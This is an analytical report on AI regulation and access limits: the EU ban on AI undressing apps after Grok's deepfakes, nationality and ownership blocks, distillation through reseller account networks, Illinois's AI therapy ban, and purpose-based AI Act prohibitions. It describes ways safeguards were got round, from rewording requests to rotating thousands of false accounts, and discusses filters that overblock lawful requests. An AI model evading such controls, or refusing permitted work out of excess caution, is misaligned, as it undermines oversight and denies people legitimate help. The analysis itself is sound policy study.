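To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art, and they must demonstrably prevent the forbidden result or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company can't defend a useless filter by showing that its competitors' filters are no better. It seems that it also can't defend a decent filter if much better ones are in common use. Measures must also be reasonable for the particular system, so a small developer may be able to do less than Google.

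The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recital, a sufficient reduction in its likelihood is enough. No classifier in the previous case prevented everything, so a court that took "reliably prevent" literally would outlaw every capable image generator. The recital's standard is workable, but someone still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the standard.

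The test gives fairly clear answers on some points for Grok as it was in January. Journalists' tests suggest that the results were foreseeable and easy to repeat. Opening another of the company's own apps isn't a technical modification, and the refusals by three competitors are good evidence of the state of the art at the time. A regulator would still have to show that the system exposed the intimate parts of identifiable people or depicted them in sexual acts, so a collection of bikini edits would not be enough.

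### Circumvention and open-source releases

The drafters expected people to get around safeguards, so a provider has to consider known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including circumvention that takes no significant technical modification. That clearly covers rewording a request or switching to another of the provider's services, but not rebuilding the model. Washington's failed printer bill was stricter because it would have required the blocking to work against skilled users too.

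The text doesn't settle the many cases between these. A skilled person can package a complicated modification as a small file that others install with a few clicks, much as happened with DeCSS. Whether that modification is still "significant" could depend on the work it took to create or on the work it takes to use. The second reading would protect victims better, because ordinary users only have to do the clicking, but it would also expose a provider to liability whenever a stranger published a convenient tool.

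The provider's duties continue after release. It must take corrective measures when it observes a circumvention or somebody reports one. A company that runs its model on its own servers can retrain a classifier. The recital suggests that it could also follow up and report cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

For open-source releases, the European Union requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. This concession is realistic, because a developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, but it also creates a gap. Before the ban applied, the think-tank researchers Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU in *Targeted and Ignored* to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A person who builds an undressing app on such a model becomes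 a provider, and the app is illegal because of its purpose. It is much harder to hold the developer of the original model responsible.

### One photograph, four requests

Suppose a woman has a full-length holiday photograph of herself in a summer dress. She uploads it to an online shop to see how a bikini would look on her. Her former boyfriend has a copy of the same photograph and uploads it to an image generator. Each of them could ask for the bikini or for a nude:

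| Request | Does the EU ban cover the picture? | Grok's rule of 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for herself in a bikini | No | Blocked |
| He asks for her in a bikini | No, though other laws may apply | Blocked |
| She asks for a nude of herself | No, if she gives explicit consent | Blocked |
| He asks for a nude of her without her consent | Yes | Blocked |

The try-on is lawful because the recital excludes applications that don't expose intimate parts, and it names try-on applications as an example. The former boyfriend's nude is forbidden. Software can apply this distinction because a classifier that examines the finished picture can tell a bikini from a nude body quite well. A provider can therefore separate these two requests without knowing anything about either person.

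The line is less clear for some swimwear. A thong seen from behind exposes the buttocks, which the recital counts as intimate parts, so a shop that sells thongs may need a customer's explicit consent before showing her a generated image of herself in one. A classifier set to catch every such image would also block part of the catalogue. The shop could avoid the problem by showing the garment only from the front, but customers would lose the rear view.

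Software can't distinguish the nude she makes from the one he makes, because the two files could be identical. Most providers will presumably refuse both. Refusal denies her something she is entitled to, but few people need a general-purpose chatbot for this, and allowing both would do far more harm to women in her position. This overblocking is more like blocking banknote copies than blocking biology questions, since few lawful users lose anything important.

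Another exception covers enhancing an existing intimate picture. Changing the background, adding text or improving the contrast doesn't count as manipulation, provided the edit doesn't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity. To apply this exception, a check has to compare the edited picture with the original. A filter that refuses any nude upload would be easier to build, but it would also block these lawful edits.

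### Proving consent

Under the recital, the provider of a system intended to generate realistic intimate images of real people should have a way to reliably collect consent from the person depicted, and to demonstrate that consent, in compliance with data protection law.

A box that the user ticks to declare "I have permission" is easy to add but proves almost nothing, because users who lack permission will lie. The service could ask the person in the photograph for a live selfie and compare the two faces. This would stop most people from using a former partner's photograph without permission, but it would fail for identical twins and might fail if someone can fake a live video. It also can't show that the person consented freely, since a partner may be there pressuring them. If two people appear in the photograph, both have to agree.

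Such a check would create a collection of faces linked to intimate pictures, which is more sensitive than the identity documents in the Discord breach. Comparing the faces on the user's own phone would reduce the danger, but the provider must be able to prove consent afterwards, perhaps years later, which gives it a reason to keep more data.

A separate exception lets doctors use AI to produce anatomical simulations or work with mammograms if the patient consents. In an emergency, they may also treat a patient who cannot consent. A general-purpose model cannot reliably confirm that a user is a doctor with an unconscious patient, so this exception will be useful mainly in specialised medical software.

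### Objections and the legislators' answer

Critics who advocate for victims mostly object that the EU acts too late and in the wrong place. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. That count includes old search results for pages that may never have contained an image. They found live pages with manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women.

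Another 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. A gateway site may not run any AI system itself, so a ban on AI systems doesn't obviously apply to it. The researchers wanted the law to cover these sites and search engines to drop every page of a domain that authorities have seized. They also proposed duties of care for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars.

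Under the older rules, a victim has to find the pictures and report them herself. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, while American and British rules now give platforms 48 hours. A woman who discovers a deepfake on a foreign site may spend weeks on paperwork, and the same picture may still appear elsewhere. Safeguards in the image generator shift some of this burden to the provider, but they don't address pictures that already exist.

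Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needed new rules, but for a different reason. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and she argues that this duty should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. If the Commission can't enforce existing law in a case about child abuse images, she asks, what can people expect when the content is more contested? Her objection has merit, but the older duty applies only to very large services. The new ban also covers smaller ones, such as an undressing app with 50,000 users.

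The opposite worry is that the law will restrict free expression too much. Point (ba) has no exception for satire, art or journalism, whereas EU copyright law has one for parody. A cartoon of a naked president is lawful, as is a picture that gives him a physically impossible body, because the ban covers only realistic depictions. A photorealistic picture of the same president as the emperor with no clothes would need his consent if it showed him fully naked. Placing him in an absurd scene wouldn't help, since the test in the recital is whether the person looks realistic, regardless of the setting.

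The threat of a large fine may also lead a cautious provider to refuse requests for pictures of swimwear, breastfeeding, dance and paintings of nudes, which the law does not require it to refuse. The regulation penalises missing safeguards but not the blocking of lawful pictures. Article 17 of the copyright directive at least pairs the duty to block infringing material with a duty not to block lawful material.

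The legislators answered the main part of this objection in recital 14. They accept that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business, but consider this justified because the ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, excludes consensual ones, and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of other systems. This seems defensible for satire, since a satirist can mock a president in many ways without a photorealistic picture of his genitals, while a woman has no comparable way to undo a convincing fake. The answer is weaker on overblocking, because a narrow legal definition doesn't oblige providers to build equally narrow filters.

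### Enforcement in the first week

The AI Act caps the fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, less than many such sites may expect to earn before anyone finds their owners. The authorities' power to take a system off the market is a greater threat to these sites than the fine.

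The Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems embedded in a very large platform. Grok meets both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other systems, including an undressing app that runs on someone else's model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

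The rules on evidence also complicate enforcement. For AI inside a very large platform, officials are supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform produces under the Digital Services Act. But they may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company under suspicion has little reason to agree.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports research for the Green group in the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Together, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been a target of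 deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

A count on the first day can't show whether enforcement will work, since no authority could have completed a case by then. But the operators had known about the ban since July and nearly all ignored the deadline, which suggests they don't expect a quick penalty. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, the AI Office responsible for coordinating enforcement was only five months old. The Greens have started a public campaign for enforcement, and Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* cites research that found sexual deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

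On the first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading through their services. Going through these companies may achieve more than pursuing each site, because a few companies control the app stores and search engines, as a few once controlled the browsers in Lessig's example. They have European offices and a lot to lose. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

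The duty to build safeguards won't stop sites built to undress people, because their operators want the forbidden result. It can work only on companies with another business to protect. It should make Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini less useful for this abuse, but some of their users will then move to the dedicated sites, as some visitors to pornography sites moved to ones without age checks. Those who switch to dedicated sites will at least have to search for one and perhaps pay it, which is more trouble than asking Grok in a reply to a woman's post.

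### The investigations of X

The new ban can't punish what Grok did in January, since it didn't yet apply. Investigators have had to use older laws on platforms.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took appropriate steps to keep people in the UK from seeing intimate images and child abuse material, removed illegal content swiftly, and protected children from pornography. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block the site.

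These duties mostly concern what people see on X and are harder to apply to the Grok website. Ofcom explained in early February that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Testers found that service to be the least protected part of Grok. Similarly, Ofcom's earlier fine against an undressing site was for failing to check its visitors' ages.

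When X announced its new restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them and kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Nine months later, in mid-October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation and on X's first quarterly report about how it handles suspected hate and terror content.

The European Commission opened its own proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform in the EU, including the risk of sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for a breach. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the case as a test that the Commission had yet to pass.

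## AI services closed to some countries, companies and professions

Some restrictions on AI services depend on who the user is and where they are, regardless of what they ask for. A teacher in Shanghai isn't allowed to use Claude to plan a lesson, and a company in Illinois isn't allowed to sell therapy from a chatbot. To apply these rules to strangers, a provider has only their network addresses, their sign-up details and the text they type.

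### Country, ownership and nationality

An AI provider usually starts with a list of the countries it serves. When someone signs up, it can check that list against the location of their network address, their phone number's country code and the country of the bank that issued their payment card. A VPN disguises only the network address, but people can also rent foreign phone numbers or buy access from resellers through accounts that have already passed every check. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or a payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

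Neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, so Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose owners put it under the control of an excluded country, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in excluded countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude to train rival models. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

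Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Rotterdam. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the Rotterdam firm, which is below the limit, even though it can outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's broader wording about control would presumably cover the firm. But Anthropic can't identify a firm's owners from a network address or a payment card, and it didn't explain how it would check. The firm's employees could also pay for their own accounts.

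### Company policy and export law

US sanctions forbid companies from providing most services to a few countries, such as North Korea. The ownership rule, by contrast, is Anthropic's own policy, and its competitors have different rules. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were selling the foreign branches of Chinese companies access to their models, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI 突然封了中国某大厂的海外账户* (2026). OpenAI had recently closed several groups of accounts linked to one of those companies.

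The export controls of June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were legally binding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls them the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. They barred foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off Americans too. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

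Anthropic's rules and the government's order excluded different people:

| User | Anthropic's own rules | US order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American living in Shanghai | Excluded | Not excluded |
| A Chinese student in Boston | Allowed | Excluded |
| A Briton in London, working for a British company | Allowed | Excluded |
| A Briton in London, working for a Chinese company's subsidiary | Excluded at work | Excluded |

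### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation is the best test of how well these limits work. Developers put many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on the useful answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it lets developers use one expensive query repeatedly.

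In February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Four months later, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

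OpenAI has reported similar evasion, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In November 2026 it disclosed that it was closing thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

Anthropic found that the developers reached Claude through commercial resellers. A reseller runs a network of accounts, spreads requests across them and replaces any account the provider bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The provider therefore sees the reseller's IP address and payment method instead of the customer's, much as a VPN shows websites its own server's address.

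The volume from each account may not look unusual either. The Alibaba-linked campaign lasted 45 days, so its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. The requests can look innocent too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

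In February Anthropic also announced better detection and stricter checks on new accounts. The Alibaba-linked campaign began two months later and produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined, so the new checks did not prevent an operation of that size. The larger number doesn't prove that distillation grew, because Anthropic may have become better at finding false accounts.

### Detection and its side effects

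In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

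The agencies recommended that providers look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, compare what each subscriber pays with how much they use, and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also advised providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training.

Altered answers could harm innocent customers more than an ordinary block does, because customers who don't know that the provider suspects them may rely on slightly worse answers instead of appealing or going elsewhere. Distillers are better placed to notice, since the agencies report that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this kind that won't make the service worse for legitimate customers. To do that, it would have to identify distillers accurately.

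OpenAI relies partly on hiding its models' reasoning, which doesn't require it to identify anyone. The models work through hard problems in a long written chain of reasoning, but users see only a summary. To test this measure, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, 新智元 reports. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to make distillation less effective, but it also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

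### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method and says AI labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research. They object to the scale of the campaigns, the false accounts and the breach of the providers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

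A breach of those terms is a matter for contract law unless a company also does something illegal, such as opening the accounts by fraud. Section 1201, the American law against breaking digital locks, probably doesn't help the providers when a company logs in with valid credentials. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some of the conduct might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments.

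China's commerce ministry called the accusations in the September advisory groundless. It said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The comparison has a weakness, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, while Claude is closed to Chinese companies.

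The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even successful distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs advanced chips.

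The evidence for the false accounts comes mainly from American companies and agencies. Anthropic traced some of the accounts through details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it sent its letter about Alibaba to two senators before a hearing on AI. Reuters' own review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents supports the claim that distillation of American models is common in China, but its examples are mostly published research and don't show who ran the false accounts.

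### Lawful users turned away

A limit on a whole country blocks far more harmless use than a classifier does. Anthropic excludes everyone in China to keep Claude from Chinese AI developers and the security services, so hospitals, schools and novelists there can't use it either. Blocking them follows the policy, but nearly all of these blocks probably prevent none of the harm the policy is meant to stop. There seems to be no public estimate of how many people there would otherwise use Claude.

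The country limit is also easier for its intended targets to get around than for other users. A large company can pay a reseller for thousands of accounts, while a teacher may give up after the first failed sign-up. Age checks have a similar weakness, but they can still be worthwhile if they stop only casual visitors, whereas a rule aimed at Alibaba has to stop Alibaba. Chinese companies that get around the limit still can't safely build a public product on accounts that Anthropic may close at any moment.

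Action against false accounts can also affect people in countries where the service is available. In early November 2026 many ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. The reports most often involved resold, shared or mass-registered accounts, and subscriptions bought in countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. Others said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts because OpenAI's system had linked them to banned ones, according to 新浪财经's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified, and OpenAI had not explained the closures when these articles appeared.

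Closing a network of accounts at once makes sense if one reseller runs them all, but accounts that share a payment card may belong to a family, and accounts that share an address may belong to people at a university. Wrongly closing an account can do more harm than wrongly blocking a request, because the user may lose saved conversations and unfinished work. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI had recently closed for "Cyber Abuse". The company restored it after 11 days and apologised.

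Stricter identity checks would reduce some of these mistakes, but everyone would have to go through them. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often used those routes to open false accounts. A nationality check would have to include Americans, because a provider has no other way to tell who is American. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Ofcom found that a typical age check costs £0.06. At that price, checking 200 million users would cost about £12 million, and inspecting passports would probably cost more. The delay for users and the risk of storing so many passports matter more than the money.

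Greenberg Traurig points out that a business customer may give foreign employees access to a restricted model without realising it, through a sales platform or programming tool that sends requests to the model in the background. Under the June order, the customer could be responsible for finding these connections and deciding which employees could use them. The provider often sees only the customer's account, so it can't do this itself.

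### Illinois's law on AI therapy

Illinois restricts a professional activity instead of a nationality. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, aims to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals provide therapy. According to Mondaq, it applies to anyone, including companies, who provides, advertises or offers therapy in the state. A company can't offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies only to suppliers, so a person who confides in a chatbot commits no offence.

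Licensed professionals may use AI for administration and as a supplementary aid. They need the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session, according to the law firm HeplerBroom. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), they can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The same source lists the Act's exemptions for religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy".

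The AI therapy service Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn how to comply, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. Blocking a state is less precise than blocking a country, because a mobile phone's network address may point to a neighbouring state. The block may therefore shut out some people in Missouri and miss some in Illinois. Blocked users can also turn to a general chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards for people in distress.

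A company could instead withdraw the product everywhere or change its label. The exemption for self-help "materials" depends on what a product claims to offer, so calling the same software a "wellness coach" instead of an "AI therapist" might make it lawful. Relabeling would be risky, because "materials" suggests books and worksheets, and a chatbot that asks about a user's panic attacks acts more like a therapist than a worksheet does.

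The state's professional regulator, the IDFPR, can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025). Particle.news reports that the agency works from complaints and that the maximum applies to each violation. Complaints are a good way to find apps that advertise therapy, but they are less likely to reveal what a general chatbot tells someone in private, since nobody else sees the conversation and the user may be glad of the help.

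### When comfort becomes therapy

The Act defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Suppose a man in Chicago tells a general chatbot that he hasn't slept since his divorce, and the chatbot sympathises and suggests a breathing exercise. He might get the same response from a friend, a self-help book or a therapist. The provider has never advertised therapy, but the answer may well improve his mental health.

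He then asks the chatbot to act as his therapist, and over the next month it discusses his childhood, sets him exercises and asks how they went. The service now works much like therapy, though the provider still advertises it as a general assistant. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) interprets the Act as prohibiting AI from engaging in therapeutic communication without a licensed professional. Under that interpretation, the Act appears to forbid the later conversations. The provider could reply that it doesn't offer therapy and that the user chose to treat the chatbot as a therapist.

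A classifier could easily stop the model from calling itself a therapist or claiming a licence. That would prevent a real deception but leave the advice unchanged. To block the advice, a classifier would have to decide when support becomes treatment, and the law doesn't define that boundary by wording alone. A strict classifier would turn away lonely or grieving people and students practising for counselling exams. It might also refuse someone who asks for help in a crisis.

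Utah's law of March 2025 is easier for software to apply. It allows mental health chatbots but requires their suppliers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A program can display that notice every time without deciding whether the conversation is therapy, though the user may still treat the chatbot as a therapist.

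## Restrictions on the purpose an AI model serves

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, and legislators added intimate deepfakes and child abuse material in 2026. A check for deepfakes can at least examine the finished image. But several of the original eight practices depend on what somebody does with the model's answer after receiving it, which a check on the text can't observe. The same difficulty arose in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

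### The eight original prohibitions

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have had the power to enforce them since that August. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they cover:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting crime from a person's profile
- building face databases by untargeted scraping
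- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places

The Forum, a privacy think tank, stresses that Article 5 prohibits practices, not technologies. It also found that no authority had announced action under these bans by early 2026.

The ban on social scoring covers scores based on people's behaviour or characteristics over time, if they lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. For example, a town council might ask a model to score residents from 1 to 100 using parking fines and neighbours' complaints. If the council uses the scores to allocate nursery places, it has probably broken the law, but if it never acts on them, nobody has suffered the treatment the ban describes. The model produces the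 same scores in both cases, so the scores alone don't show whether the ban applies.

The ban on crime prediction applies when an assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. When a detective uploads a suspect's profile, the provider sees only that profile and can't tell whether the detective also has other evidence, such as a fingerprint.

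### How the bans reach general-purpose systems

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, say that the bans also cover general-purpose systems. Providers shouldn't market a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way, and deployers are responsible for how they use it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. When a ban concerns a purpose, that is often the deployer, because it knows why it wants the answer.

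OpenAI passes much of the responsibility to its customers. Its *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* mentions "certain technical safeguards" without describing them, and says the company also expects individuals, developers and businesses to obey the law. It then restates the eight bans in simpler language and tells customers not to use OpenAI's services for any of them. This puts the duty on the people who have the relevant facts, but it doesn't help OpenAI find out whether they comply.

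### Ranking 200 employees by stress

Suppose a personnel manager in Lyon uploads a week of chat messages from 200 employees and asks a model to rank the senders by signs of stress. The ban on AI that infers the "emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions" may not cover this request, although it looks like a clear violation, because the request may fail one of the four conditions in the Commission's guidelines. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that all four must be met for the ban to apply.

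The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban's own wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from it. Written words alone don't count as biometric data, so the manager's request is probably outside the ban. The ban would apply if the request included recordings of the employees' calls or data on how each person types.

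The manager might then rely on the exception for systems "put in place or into the market for medical or safety reasons", but this exception is narrow under the guidelines. They don't allow general monitoring of stress at work on health or safety grounds, even if the manager is sincerely concerned about the staff's wellbeing. A clinic using a certified medical device to treat a patient would have a much better case.

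To apply the ban correctly, a provider would need several facts that the request may not contain:

| Fact that affects the answer | What the provider can see |
|---|---|
| Whether the ranking relies on biometric data | The uploaded file, but not always how another program produced it |
| Whether the senders are employees | Names and messages, which could also come from customers or club members |
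| Whether the purpose is medical or safety-related | Whatever the user says it is |
| Whether EU law applies | A billing address and a network address, but perhaps not where the ranking will be used |

The first fact is harder to establish than it seems, because a transcription program may add notes such as "voice trembling" to the transcript of a phone call. A model that ranks the transcripts would then rely partly on the employees' voices, even though it never received a recording.

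The manager could also avoid an obvious request. A short program could send each message to the model separately and ask how tense it sounds on a scale from 1 to 10, and the manager could then sort the scores in a spreadsheet. No request would include the ranking or indicate that the writers work for the same company. A person checking the tone of their own email might ask the same question.

OpenAI's summary of the ban is broader than the law because it omits the condition about biometric data. It prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces or education unless a medical or safety exception applies. A classifier that followed this wording would block the manager's text-only request, although the Act's ban probably doesn't cover it. It might also block an employee who asks whether a colleague's email sounds angry. Blocking the manager may still be better for the staff. A system that Article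 5 doesn't ban can be unlawful under other rules, and data protection law may forbid the ranking.

These details also make it hard to test whether models handle the ban correctly. A benchmark could count how often a model refuses to rank employees by stress, but a higher refusal rate wouldn't necessarily mean better compliance. A useful test would have to vary the hidden facts, but a model that received the same words each time couldn't tell the cases apart. It could ask the manager about the purpose but couldn't check the reply.

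### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general version of this argument in their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property". They argue that whether an output is safe depends on its context, which an attacker can withhold from the model. For example, the text of a phishing email may be indistinguishable from an ordinary business message, because the malicious content is on the page it links to. They conclude that making the model itself "safe" will do little to prevent misuse, and that defences should mostly be outside the model.

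*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most capable AI models more often considers dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

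Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either, which seems right. Child abuse images are illegal in nearly every context, so a model needs little information about the user to refuse them. Stress rankings are much closer to the cases Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

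Because a single request lacks context, other replies rely on context from elsewhere, for example the account's history. If the Lyon manager's program sends 200 messages every Monday, each with a staff number attached, the provider has good evidence of routine monitoring. This works less well if the manager uses the program once or spreads the requests across accounts, as the resellers who helped Chinese developers did.

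A provider could get other evidence of a customer's purpose by vetting the customer before giving it access. It could ask a company that sells personnel software what the product does with employees' messages, and read the company's marketing. It could approve an occupational health clinic for uses that it denies to others. But an applicant that answers truthfully may change its product a year later, and vetting every small business would cost far more than checking a few hundred security firms.

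Logging and audits can cover what happens after the model answers. If a customer must record who received each ranking and what they did with it, an auditor can compare those records with promotions and dismissals. The auditor might find that the ten people at the top of the list all lost their jobs. Audits can help punish and deter misuse, but they come too late to prevent the first case. Someone must also store sensitive information about 200 people who never agreed to talk to the model. The customer could keep the logs under its own control to protect those people's privacy, but it could then alter or delete them.

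### Anthropic's two restrictions

In its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic couldn't inspect the government's classified work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual policy for them, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

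Anthropic couldn't enforce either prohibition with software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

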